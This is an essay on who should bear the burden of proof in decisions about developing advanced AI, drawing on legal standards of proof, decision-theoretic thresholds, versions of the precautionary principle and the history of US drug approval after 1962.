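# The burden of proof between AI planners and AI decentralists

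## What a burden of proof settles between AI planners and decentralists

In disputes about whether to go ahead with developing advanced artificial intelligence, the side with the burden of proof must supply the evidence and loses if it is inconclusive. The typical case is a company about to train a model much stronger than any it has trained before. The model does not exist yet, and tests on weaker models may not carry over to it, so the company cannot show that it will be safe and critics cannot show that it will be dangerous. Somebody still has to decide whether training begins, and with so little evidence, the decision depends heavily on which side has to prove its case.

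Planners want the transition to advanced AI to follow a designed path, with steps fixed by law, treaty or agreement. Decentralists want the path to emerge as many independent actors try things, with mistakes corrected afterward. PauseAI, which campaigns for a worldwide halt to work on the most capable models, is in the planning camp. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, leans the same way. He thinks a handful of unregulated companies racing for market share is likely to produce the worst outcomes, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. Max More, the philosopher behind the proactionary principle, is a decentralist. His principle holds that anyone who would restrict an innovation must justify the restriction.

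Many people hold some of both views, so the labels "planner" and "decentralist" fit positions on a particular proposal better than they fit people. In September, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention could keep up. According to Karpf, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, and compared the spread of good safety practice among competing firms to Adam Smith's invisible hand. The same essay outlines legislation with speed limits on AI that improves itself.

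### Burden, standard and default

Lawyers have the most developed vocabulary for decisions on inconclusive evidence, and they split the burden of proof in two. The burden of production determines which party must present evidence at a given point in the proceedings. The burden of persuasion determines which party loses if the evidence is closely balanced. Justice O'Connor (2005) drew this distinction for the US Supreme Court in *Schaffer v. Weast*, a case in which the ruling changed when the burden of persuasion moved. The parents of Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities, thought the schooling plan offered by their Maryland school district was inadequate, and asked for the cost of a private school. An administrative judge found the evidence close, put the burden of persuasion on the parents, and ruled for the district. A federal court then held that the district bore the burden.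 The judge reconsidered, found the evidence in "equipoise", and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents because they were the party seeking relief. People who argue about the burden of proof for AI nearly always mean the burden of persuasion.

A burden of proof also needs a standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden. Underwood (1977), in *The Thumb on the Scales of Justice*, describes the standard as the width of a zone in which a dispute is too close to call. In most civil cases the standard is a preponderance of the evidence, and the zone covers little more than an exact tie. Proof beyond reasonable doubt makes the zone much wider, and the prosecution loses any case that falls inside it, even if guilt is somewhat more likely than innocence. In a survey Underwood cites, over half of the judges put preponderance at a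 probability of 55%, and nearly two thirds put proof beyond reasonable doubt at 90% or more.

The choice of standard also seems to affect verdicts, though Underwood considers the experiments inconclusive. In a mock trial at the London School of Economics with weak evidence against the defendant, 41% of jurors convicted when they only had to think guilt more likely than not, compared with 18% of those who had to feel "sure and certain". A demand that AI developers "prove safety" leaves most of the question open until somebody specifies the standard of proof.

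The default is what happens if nobody proves anything. For AI, the default could be that development continues or that it stops. Courts ordinarily favour the existing state of affairs, so the plaintiff, who wants to change it, bears the risk of failing to persuade. That rule gives no clear answer for AI, because a planner's new law and a developer's much stronger system would both be changes.

Officials can also award ties to one side as a matter of policy. The US Department of Labor did this for miners with black lung disease under its "true doubt" rule, which favored the person claiming benefits if the evidence was evenly balanced. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1994 in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries*, in an opinion by Justice O'Connor.

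One exception to the ordinary rule favors planners. In fairness, a party may not have to prove facts that only its opponent knows, and developers know far more about their models than anyone outside. O'Connor accepted that schools have a similar advantage over parents, but found that Congress had addressed it by giving parents access to the school's records and to an independent evaluation at public expense. Legislators could likewise require developers to produce their test results while leaving the burden of persuasion on those who want restraint. Under such a split, Underwood explains, the party that must produce evidence loses if it produces none. Once there is enough evidence to make the issue a real contest, the other party loses unless it persuades.

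### Danger, remedy and product

Arguments about the burden of proof often make no progress because the people arguing have different claims in mind. One claim is that advanced AI is dangerous in general. Another is that a particular treaty, licence or pause would reduce the danger. Somebody can accept the first claim and still doubt the second, for instance because a pause in one country might push training into another. A third claim is that a particular model a company wants to release is safe. Failing to prove that AI is dangerous in general does not show that this model is safe.

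Opponents of a moratorium on AI research and campaigners for a pause can both be right about the burden of proof, because they apply it to different claims. Opponents argue that governments do not pause most new technologies, so advocates must show that the benefits of a moratorium would clearly outweigh its drawbacks. Campaigners argue that companies should have to prove their systems safe.

In an exchange on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, one participant proposed dividing the burden of proof between the two sides. Those who fear AI had to show that it could be dangerous in principle, which this participant thought they had done, and manufacturers should now have to show that specific systems are safe. The other participant found this sensible, but replied that a general pause comes closer to making developers prove that AI in the abstract can be safe.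 That is much harder to prove than the safety of one model, and perhaps impossible while the pause lasts. Amodei also treats the claims separately. He accepts the danger, rejects a pause as the remedy, and believes that careful developers can make a safe product.

Decentralists have their own reason for making planners prove the remedy. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place rather than general scientific rules, and that almost everybody has some that others lack. A farmer may know that one corner of a field drains poorly. People can use such knowledge only if the decisions that depend on it are left to them or made with their active cooperation, so a central planner lacks much of the knowledge the job requires. *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2021), a post on the economics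 blog Cafe Hayek, argues that anyone who wants an authority to improve on the market must therefore explain how the authority would acquire that knowledge. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* extends the argument to economies planned by AI, and adds that some knowledge does not exist until somebody takes a risk. Sony's own research found no demand for a portable tape player that could not record, and the demand appeared only after the company launched the Walkman in 1979.

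Hayek was writing about how to allocate resources, and his argument applies only partly to AI policy. It bears on the choice of remedies, because a licensing office will know less than developers and their customers about what is worth building, and will sometimes block things it should have allowed. But forbidding one kind of training run takes far less knowledge than running an economy, and Hayek's point has little to do with whether AI is dangerous. The Cosmos Institute also defends markets by arguing that an entrepreneur who bets wrong loses his own capital, while a society that dismantles its price system makes a collective bet it cannot reverse. A planner could describe building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, as the same kind of collective bet, since everyone would share the losses.

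### A threshold for restraint

How likely must catastrophe be before restraint is worth its price? Over-planning is the error of restraining AI that would have turned out well. Under-planning is the error of permitting AI that turns out catastrophic. Let over-planning cost C and under-planning cost L, and let p be the probability of catastrophe if nobody restrains the technology. Restraint is a mistake only if the AI would have been fine, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Permission is a mistake only if the AI is catastrophic, so its expected cost is pL. Restraint is the cheaper choice when

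pL > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C/(C + L).

If C is 1, the threshold is 10% when L is 9 and 1% when L is 99. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, roughly the civil courts' preponderance standard. A planner who is right about the stakes therefore does not have to show that catastrophe is likely. With L at 99, a 2% chance is enough, so a decentralist cannot rebut the planner just by saying that disaster is improbable.

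The legal scholar John Kaplan applied the same reasoning to juries in 1968. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13: Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* gives a version in which a jury should convict if the probability of guilt exceeds 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di the harm of convicting an innocent one. If restraint takes the place of conviction, this is the same formula as C/(C + L). Criminal courts require a high probability of guilt rather than a low one because they regard wrongful conviction as the worse error. If it is nine times worse, the threshold is 90%.

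Doctors face a similar choice when they must decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a treatment whose benefit to the sick is nine times its harm to the healthy. Such a treatment is worth giving when the probability of disease is above 10%. In the study, 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, considered cases of pulmonary embolism and leukaemia. Fewer chose to treat as the ratio of benefit to harm fell, as the rule predicts. But a model that also included intuition and anticipated regret matched their choices better than the formula did, so even professionals given the numbers do not decide by calculation alone.

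For AI, the numbers are in dispute, and C is not small. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people would die because of a needless delay. Some opponents of a pause go further and argue that the global enforcement it requires could end in permanent tyranny. If they are right, C is itself a catastrophe and the ratio of L to C is far below 99.

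The rule also assumes that restraint works perfectly. If restraint would remove only part of the danger, the probability of disaster must be higher to justify it. The rule leaves out option value, which is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. It also assumes that the probability of disaster is independent of the size of the gains and losses, which *The threshold model revisited* treats as a special case in medicine. This assumption looks doubtful for AI, since a more capable system plausibly brings both larger benefits and a greater chance of disaster.

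Koppl's *Comment on Laudan* (2018) raises a different problem with thresholds of this kind, which is that they change which cases are brought. Koppl was answering a proposal to convict repeat offenders on weaker evidence, and pointed out that the police would then have more reason to pin unsolved crimes on them. Similarly, AI developers could have more reason to raise alarms about competitors if an alarm that looked only 1% likely to be correct were enough to stop a training run.

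### Comparing priors instead

The formula does not include a burden of proof. Anyone who knew p, C and L could work out the answer, no matter who had supplied the evidence. A contributor to the EA Forum has similarly argued that people should stop assigning burdens of proof in policy debates and instead state their prior, the probability they hold before they look at the disputed evidence, and give reasons for it. The contributor complained that talk of burdens ends conversations, because it gives one side nothing to do, and that it hides a choice of comparison. For example, someone who says that vaccine advocates bear the burden, because it is unusual to put things in one's body, has already decided to class vaccines with other things people put in their bodies. With an AI pause, the choice is whether to start from the record of new technologies in general, the case of an approaching meteor,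 or polls of experts.

Suppose everyone agrees that a system should be restrained if the probability that it is dangerous is above 10%. Someone who starts at 20% will favour restraint until the developer brings evidence at least 2.25 times as likely to appear if the system is safe as if it is dangerous. Someone who starts at 2% will favour going ahead until a critic brings evidence about 5.4 times as likely to appear if the system is dangerous as if it is safe. Each will think the burden plainly lies on the other side, though they differ only in their starting probability. Koppl shows that a strong prior can outweigh contrary evidence. If conviction requires a 70% probability of guilt, and a defendant's record alone puts the jurors above that, they may convict even when the trial evidence points towards innocence. A regulator with a high enough prior could likewise stop a model whose test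 results were reassuring.

Priors still do not tell an institution what to do when its members disagree about them. Another participant in the forum discussion noted that each side can state its own prior and stop there. Private individuals can leave the disagreement unresolved, but a licensing office must eventually approve or reject each application. Its staff will hold different priors and it ought to treat applicants alike, so it needs a rule for applications that the evidence does not settle.

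Underwood quotes the view that nobody can rationally decide a lawsuit without a burden of proof, but notes that at least one scholar thinks burdens almost never help. O'Connor likewise expected very few school disputes to end in an exact tie. The burden may therefore seldom decide much in ordinary civil courts. It is likely to matter more for frontier AI, because evidence about a model that hasn't been trained yet is usually weak, and under a demanding standard the default would decide most cases. Legislators can use priors to help choose that default, but they cannot avoid having one. If they pass no law, the default is that a company can start training without anyone's permission.

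## The precautionary principle: restraint before harm is proved

The precautionary principle is the best-known argument for reversing that default. In its basic form, it holds that uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to postpone restraint. It emerged in West Germany in the 1970s in response to acid rain and pollution of the North Sea, and diplomats have since written it into treaties on the climate, biodiversity, chemicals and the oceans. More than twenty definitions exist, and they differ on who must prove what.

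### The Rio and Wingspread texts

The most widely known version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). If the damage threatened is serious or irreversible, governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective steps to protect the environment. They can still reject a measure as too expensive, and Principle 15 does not specify who must supply the evidence. The New Zealand Treasury has taken the view that under versions like this one, the burden of proof generally stays with those who want restraint.

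Six years later, the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, published in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precaution whenever an activity threatens to harm health or the environment. It adds that whoever proposes the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". The harm need not be serious or irreversible, and the statement does not mention cost. SEHN complained that existing methods of risk assessment gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove what had hurt them.

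In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) classes the Rio version as weak and the Wingspread version as strong. A "super-strong" version comes from Brent Blackwelder, president of Friends of the Earth, who told the US Senate in 2002 that risky activities should stop until science shows that the damage will not occur. Blackwelder set a standard of proof as well as assigning the burden. Read literally, that standard is 100% certainty, which is higher than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Wingspread signatories named no standard, but SEHN explained that those responsible for an activity must vouch for its harmlessness, which comes close to Blackwelder's position.

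Under the Rio wording, a government could restrict a new AI model without first proving it dangerous, but if the government did nothing, the company could release it. Under the Wingspread wording, the company would first have to show that the model was safe, as drug makers must before they sell a new medicine.

### Judges and the reversed burden

When France announced a new round of underground nuclear tests at two Pacific atolls, New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice (1995) to reopen a case from 1974. The court refused, and Judge Christopher Weeramantry dissented. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) reports that Weeramantry thought it logical to reverse the burden of proof when a state threatens irreversible damage, because that state may hold most of the relevant information. His dissent still examined whether New Zealand had made out a prima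 facie case, meaning one strong enough to win if unanswered, so New Zealand had to show something before France had to respond.

The WTO Appellate Body's 1998 decision in the beef hormones dispute did not reject Weeramantry's view, though it is easy to misread that way. The European Communities had banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada complained. A lower panel put the burden of proof on Europe, the side that had imposed the restriction. The Appellate Body reversed this because it found no basis for it in the agreement on food safety measures. The complaining countries had to make a prima facie case before Europe had to answer. This was the ordinary rule for such disputes, and the Appellate Body did not derive it from the precautionary principle.

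The WTO judges declined to decide whether the precautionary principle had become part of general international law, and held that it could not override a government's duty to base its measures on a risk assessment. They also told panels to bear in mind that responsible governments commonly act cautiously when lives are at risk. So a government that restricts a product does not have to prove its case from the outset, but it cannot rely on precaution instead of a risk assessment.

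An Australian judge accepted a reversal of the burden of proof in 2006, under strict conditions. In *Telstra v Hornsby Shire Council*, residents feared radiation from a planned mobile phone mast. Justice Brian Preston held that the burden moves to the developer only if there is both a threat of serious or irreversible damage and scientific uncertainty about its extent. The decision-maker must then treat the threat as real unless the developer shows that it is negligible. Preston found no such threat from the mast, and Telstra won. Four years later, the international court that had heard New Zealand's request ruled on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills. Druzin and colleagues quote its finding that a precautionary approach might help to interpret the two countries' treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof.

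### From nuclear tests to AI developers

Druzin and colleagues, who teach law in Hong Kong, apply Weeramantry's reasoning to AI. They argue that precaution can cover a dangerous technology because treaties and courts have already extended it from the environment to public health. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, but many leading researchers are worried, and waiting for proof might mean acting too late. They quote a plea by small island states during the climate negotiations of 1991: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." They think the burden should fall on developers, who ought to understand the dangers of their products before selling them. Under their proposal, governments would keep an AI product off the market until someone fully understood its potential harms, including any threat to human existence.

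The paper concedes that this reversal does not yet have enough international support. It also offers a weaker reading, in which precaution justifies restrictions but does not require them. A government that restricted AI on incomplete evidence could then defend itself against a claim that it had broken its trade obligations. In a dispute over asbestos, for example, the WTO's appeal judges allowed governments to rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. Under this weaker reading, developers have nothing to prove if a government chooses not to act.

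The comparison between AI developers and France is imperfect. France presumably had data about its atolls that it could have handed over, whereas AI developers know more than outsiders but still do not fully understand how their models work. Druzin and colleagues themselves quote a warning that the creators of these systems cannot understand, predict or reliably control them. If nobody has the information, reversing the burden of proof does not reveal it, and the developer loses. Probably no current frontier model could meet a standard of full understanding. Weeramantry's argument therefore better supports requiring developers to produce the evidence they have than ruling against them whenever doubt remains. A rule about market access would also miss any harm that occurs while a company trains a model or uses it internally.

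### Sunstein's paralysis objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the strong form in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Regulation carries risks too, so a rule that nobody may act until they have shown their action is harmless would also stop regulators. Sunstein called the principle paralysing because it rules out regulation, inaction and everything in between. For example, a country that gives up nuclear power for fear of an accident may burn more coal, and air pollution from coal is certain to kill people. The weak form avoids this problem, but Sunstein considers it a truism, because no rational society waits for unambiguous evidence of harm.

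In the case of AI, the objection is that a pause would also do harm, for instance by delaying cures or by letting careless developers overtake careful ones. The pause might even be irreversible. Defenders of the Wingspread statement could reply that the burden falls only on new activities, and that refraining is not an activity. But a worldwide ban would need inspectors and sanctions, and setting those up is as much a new activity as training a model.

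The OECD's *The PP and innovation*, a chapter on the precautionary principle in energy policy, illustrates the difficulty with the example of a regulator who has modern scientific knowledge and must decide whether to approve the first steam engine. The regulator might refuse because of global warming, but refusal would also have prevented the rise in living standards that followed, and nobody in the early 1800s could have estimated the probability of either. The OECD's solution is to avoid all-or-nothing decisions. The regulator could approve the engine, run small trials and review the effects periodically. This is close to what decentralists want, and it works as long as early mistakes are small enough to learn from. Planners doubt that early mistakes with superintelligence would be that small.

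According to Druzin and colleagues, Sunstein accepts an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" as an exception for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. Regulators should then allow a large margin of safety and choose the least costly way of achieving it. Druzin and colleagues point out that John McGinnis, who opposes regulating AI for existential risk, cites Sunstein's criticisms of precaution even though this exception seems to cover AI. The exception needs limits, because if any imaginable catastrophe could trigger it, people could invoke it against regulation as easily as against AI.

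### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed such limits in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Gardiner starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Followed everywhere, this rule is absurd. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out that it would make someone turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a tedious one in New York, because the plane to Chicago might crash. John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, thought it suitable only under special conditions, and Gardiner restricts the precautionary principle to cases that meet them:

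- The people deciding have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could end in outcomes they cannot accept.

Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic, which rules out far-fetched disasters. The job in Chicago fails the test because anyone can look up how often planes crash, and because the better job matters a great deal.

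Advanced AI plausibly meets the condition about probabilities. There has been no earlier superintelligence to provide a failure rate, and experts' guesses differ widely. In a 2022 survey cited by Druzin and colleagues, over a third of AI researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The condition is less likely to hold for a slightly improved version of a model already in use, because its developer can draw on tests and experience. It also fails for anyone who is confident that the risk is tiny or overwhelming, since they can compare p with C/(C + L).

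The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. In climate policy, to which Gardiner applied the principle, the main benefit of doing nothing is somewhat faster growth. The hoped-for benefits of AI include cures for most major diseases. These are not a minor extra to someone with a fatal illness, who is certain to die under the cautious option. A planner can answer that restraint would only delay the cures, and that most people can wait. That is a good answer for healthy people, but it doesn't help those who would die before the cures arrived. Whether the condition holds therefore depends on how long the restraint lasts and on whose interests count for most.

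Human extinction is clearly unacceptable, but maximin favours restraint only if the worst outcome of restraint is better. If enforcing a worldwide ban could end in permanent tyranny, both options have a terrible worst case, and the rule gives little guidance. Licensing the largest training runs carries less risk of tyranny than a worldwide ban. But it would improve the worst case only if it prevented extinction, and a weaker measure may be less likely to do so.

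People also disagree about what is realistic. When California debated SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, the industry group Chamber of Progress objected that the bill would force developers into "speculative fiction" about machines running amok. Druzin and colleagues respond with a long list of prominent researchers who take the danger seriously. Concern among so many experts seems enough to make a scenario realistic, though not likely. Planners should apply the same test to the prospect of tyranny before they dismiss it.

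Gardiner's conditions thus fit superintelligence better than they fit the next ordinary model, though the condition about gains is doubtful even for superintelligence. Accepting the conditions would free planners from having to say how probable the catastrophe is, but they would still have to show that it is realistic and that the benefits forgone are small by comparison.

### Ruin as a repeated gamble

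In *The Precautionary Principle*, Taleb, Read, Douady and colleagues (2014) restrict the principle to ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. They would leave local harms, even severe ones, to ordinary risk management. The innovator bears the burden of proof only if the harm could spread through the whole system and be irreversible, and must then show with near-certainty that the innovation is safe. They exempt small-scale nuclear energy under this test but not genetically modified crops, a classification that many biologists would reject.

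Their main argument is that any constant yearly risk of ruin, however small, makes ruin almost certain in the long run. If every year carries an independent 1% chance of ruin, the chance of surviving n years is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% after ten years, 37% after a century and less than 1% after five centuries. People can earn back lost money but cannot recover from ruin, so a risk that looks worth taking once may be foolish to take repeatedly. The distinction between ruin and lesser harms also answers some of Sunstein's examples. Air pollution from coal kills many people without ending civilisation, so governments can weigh it against other harms in the usual way.

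The 37% figure assumes that the risk stays the same every year and that each year's outcome is independent. AI development resembles this in some ways, because several companies keep training stronger models and each model could fail in a way that its predecessors did not. If ten successive models each carried an independent 1% risk, the chance of surviving all ten would be about 90%.

But much of the uncertainty about AI may come from a single unknown, such as whether safety methods will work on systems more intelligent than people. Suppose there is a 1% chance that they will fail, leading to disaster, and a 99% chance that they will work every time. The chance of surviving a century of development is then 99% rather than 37%, because further years add no new risk. The yearly risk may also change. If it started at 1% and halved every year, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about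 98%. If it rose as models became more capable, the chance of surviving a century could be far below 37%.

The first superintelligence may be closer to one large gamble than to a series of small ones. Druzin and colleagues, who favour strong precaution, think humanity may get only one chance to get it right. If so, the case for restraint depends on the size of that single risk, and the way risks accumulate over repeated gambles matters little. One gamble with extinction may still be unacceptable because L is enormous, but the threshold C/(C + L) already accounts for that. If AI could have reduced other dangers, a long pause would itself be a repeated gamble. A yearly 0.1% chance of ruin from nuclear war or a pandemic leaves about a 90% chance of surviving a century. A rule against risking ruin doesn't help when both options carry some risk of it, so somebody has to compare the probabilities.

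### Counting the costs of both errors

In 2013 the European Risk Forum, an industry group, proposed an "innovation principle" to complement the precautionary principle, under which officials considering a new policy should assess and address its effect on innovation. The OECD notes that the innovation principle has no legal basis, though EU officials use it as a guideline. In 2019 Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, urged governments to adopt it for AI instead of the precautionary principle. Like Max More's proactionary principle, their version allows restrictions only after someone has made a compelling case for them.

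Kaivanto, an economist at Lancaster University, argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible. Supporters of the strong forms treat something, such as an ecosystem or technical progress, as too important to trade against anything else. In effect, they count the loss from one of the two errors as infinite, and no calculation can reconcile people who do this for opposite errors. The weak forms count both losses as finite, so a regulator can compare them.

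Kaivanto makes the comparison with signal detection theory, a method for making decisions on noisy evidence. The regulator sees a score that sums up the scientific evidence of harm. Harmful innovations score higher on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. The measure d′ is the distance between their averages divided by the standard deviation. If d′ is 0, the evidence is no better than a coin toss, while at 2 a harmful innovation picked at random outscores a harmless one 92% of the time.

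The regulator restrains everything that scores above a chosen cutoff. A low cutoff stops more harmless innovations, and a high one lets more harmful ones through. As before, let p be the probability of harm before the evidence comes in, C the cost of wrongly restraining and L the cost of wrongly permitting. The ratio of the expected costs is

R = (1 − p)C / (pL).

If harmless innovations score 0 on average and the standard deviation is 1, the cutoff with the lowest expected cost is

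x* = d′/2 + (ln R)/d′.

When R is 1, the cutoff lies halfway between the two averages. As L grows, R shrinks and the cutoff falls, so weaker evidence justifies restraint. Because the formula divides ln R by d′, L, C and the prior affect the cutoff most when the evidence is poor. The table shows the results when L is 99 times C.

| Prior probability of harm | Quality of evidence | Harmless systems restrained | Harmful systems restrained |
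|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Good (d′ = 2) | 26% | 91% |
| 2% | Poor (d′ = 0.2) | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | Good (d′ = 2) | 9% | 74% |
| 0.5% | Poor (d′ = 0.2) | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

The regulator can mostly tell harmful systems from harmless ones when the evidence is good. If the evidence is poor, it restrains almost every system at a prior of 2% and almost none at 0.5%.

Kaivanto matches these two extremes to the two principles. At one extreme, hardly any result that current science could produce would change the decision to restrain, so there is no point in postponing it. This is a red light, and it gives the Rio wording a precise meaning. At the other extreme, hardly any result would justify restraint, and the innovation gets a green light. Between them is an amber light, under which the regulator waits and monitors. A regulator can therefore accept both weak principles without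 contradiction, because both follow from the same formula under different costs, priors and evidence.

The model also addresses Sunstein's objection by counting the harm done by regulation as a cost. Kaivanto's example is the phase-out of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Some substitutes proved toxic in animal tests, and some were many times more expensive, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. Including such harms makes a red light less likely but does not rule it out. These harms differ between measures, so the regulator has to do the calculation separately for each proposed licence, limit or ban. If several measures pass, the regulator picks the one with the highest net benefit. The cost of wrongly permitting a harmful technology should include the lost option value.

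Many regulators already run "sandboxes", supervised trials that usually last about six months and work something like the amber light. The small scale limits the damage from a mistake, and the regulator learns more about both errors. But Kaivanto doubts that sandboxes can cover foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as chatbots. These models have so many possible uses, including malicious ones, that nobody can list all the consequences of a mistake. Interest groups would also dispute every number in the formula. People who do not trust the science will act as if d′ were zero, so some will demand an end to all restrictions and others an end to AI development.

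Neither weak principle includes a rule about who bears the burden of proof, which is partly why they are compatible. If a product has a few known uses, a regulator may be able to estimate the costs well enough not to need one. For frontier AI, the developer and its critics will offer very different estimates of C and L, and the regulator will need a way to choose between them when it cannot tell who is right.

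## Drug approval: makers must prove safety first

American drug law has put the burden of proof on the maker since 1962. If the evidence about a new medicine is inconclusive, the medicine stays off the market. Planners cite this as a precedent for making AI companies prove that their models are safe, and decentralists cite it as a warning about the drawbacks of such a rule. Economists have studied it closely because Congress tightened the law abruptly, which let them compare the periods before and after the change.

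### From free sale to proof of effectiveness

Until 1938, a company could sell a medicine in the United States without first showing that it was safe. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of that year required manufacturers to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe under stated conditions of use. The FDA could reject an application because the testing was inadequate, but if it did not reject the application within sixty days, the company could start selling the drug.

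The 1938 law did not require evidence that a drug worked. Seidman's 1977 essay *The Politics of Policy Analysis* explains that the FDA still considered effectiveness when it judged life-saving drugs. The FDA's commissioner said that under the dictionary definition of "safety" the agency would have had to take insulin off the market.

Thalidomide, a sedative, then caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. In the United States, FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey used the existing law to block its sale because the manufacturer had not tested it properly. Patients still received the drug, because companies could distribute experimental drugs with almost no supervision. Doctors gave it to about 20,000 Americans, 624 of them reported as pregnant, and did not legally have to tell them it was experimental. The drug caused deformities in ten American babies.

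Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments. Before testing a drug on people, a company now had to submit animal test results and a detailed plan for the human trials, and the subjects had to consent. Before selling the drug, the company had to supply evidence that it was safe and "substantial evidence" that it worked, the latter from adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. The amendments also effectively ended automatic approval after sixty days, so a delay by officials now kept a drug off the market.

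In practice, the standard of proof is lower than the wording suggests. A statistician who advised the FDA told Seidman that none of the tests he examined would pass if the agency applied the highest standards. Even so, companies submitted far more evidence over time. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a new product in 1938, 430 pages for another in 1958, and about 72,000 pages for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968.

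### The fall in new drugs

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known study of the amendments in 1973. He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs based on a compound that nobody has sold before. An average of 42 a year reached the American market from 1951 to 1962, and only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many would have arrived without the amendments, he used data from 1948 to 1962 to model how the supply of new drugs responded to demand, measured by things like the number of prescriptions. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, according to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), which is critical of the FDA. Peltzman attributed the entire shortfall to the amendments.

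Peltzman also estimated the gains and losses to consumers in dollars. They saved roughly $100 million a year that they would have spent on ineffective drugs. They lost $300 million to $400 million because fewer new drugs appeared and manufacturers could tell doctors less about them, and about $50 million more because competition was weaker. The net loss was $250 million to $350 million a year. His estimate of the savings was small because he found that little money had been wasted on ineffective drugs. Demand for a typical new drug was about the same four years after launch, which suggested that advertising had not fooled doctors for long. Senator Gaylord Nelson objected that popularity with doctors proves little, and named a drug that they often prescribed although most experts thought they should rarely use it.

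The weakest part of Peltzman's study is its explanation of the shortfall. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), point out that Peltzman attributed to regulation every change that demand did not explain. Companies might have used up the easier discoveries during the 1950s. Advances in toxicology might have made testing more expensive whatever the law required. Thalidomide might have made doctors and companies more cautious. The economist Stanley Lebergott told Congress that even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing", this caution alone would have reduced the number of new drugs.

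Grabowski and colleagues used Britain to separate these explanations. British companies faced the same scientific difficulties and the same shock from thalidomide, but Britain did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the British decline reflects every cause except the American rules, those rules roughly doubled the cost of each new drug. Using regressions, Grabowski and colleagues estimated that the rules multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3, accounting for more than a third of the total increase.

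This is better evidence than Peltzman's, though the British data begin only in 1960. The estimate may well be too low, because British companies also developed drugs for the American market and had to meet its rules. Still, by this estimate, other causes account for much of the decline, so Peltzman probably overstated the effect of the amendments.

A fall in the number of new drugs does little harm if the missing ones would have been useless. The FDA argued that the flow of important new drugs had stayed stable, but most academic lists of important drugs also showed a decline. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971, reviewed the medical evidence on them and surveyed doctors. He concluded that Britain had gained more from getting drugs early than it had lost through side effects. The disputed drugs included the heart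 medicines practolol and oxprenolol, which could help some patients with asthma who could not tolerate the American alternative. Some side effects of these two drugs were discovered only after they went on sale in Britain, which is an argument for demanding more evidence before approval.

None of these studies reliably counts the lives lost to delay and the lives saved by caution. Peltzman tried to compare the harm from an occasional disaster like thalidomide with the harm from getting major treatments late, but nobody knew how often either would happen. He thought it safest to conclude that the amendments had so far neither made drugs significantly safer nor held back any extraordinary advance. He still suggested that Americans would be better off accepting a higher risk of disaster to get treatments sooner. An economist on a government review panel thought the evidence was too weak for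 any firm judgment about the overall effect on consumers.

Covid vaccines are a clearer case. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, finds that their accelerated approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits because it rescued economic activity and improved health. He adds that patients often use untested treatments outside the FDA's control while they wait for an approved one, which makes delay less safe than it looks. Similarly, customers waiting for a carefully tested AI model could use a less carefully tested one in the meantime.

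### Visible and invisible victims

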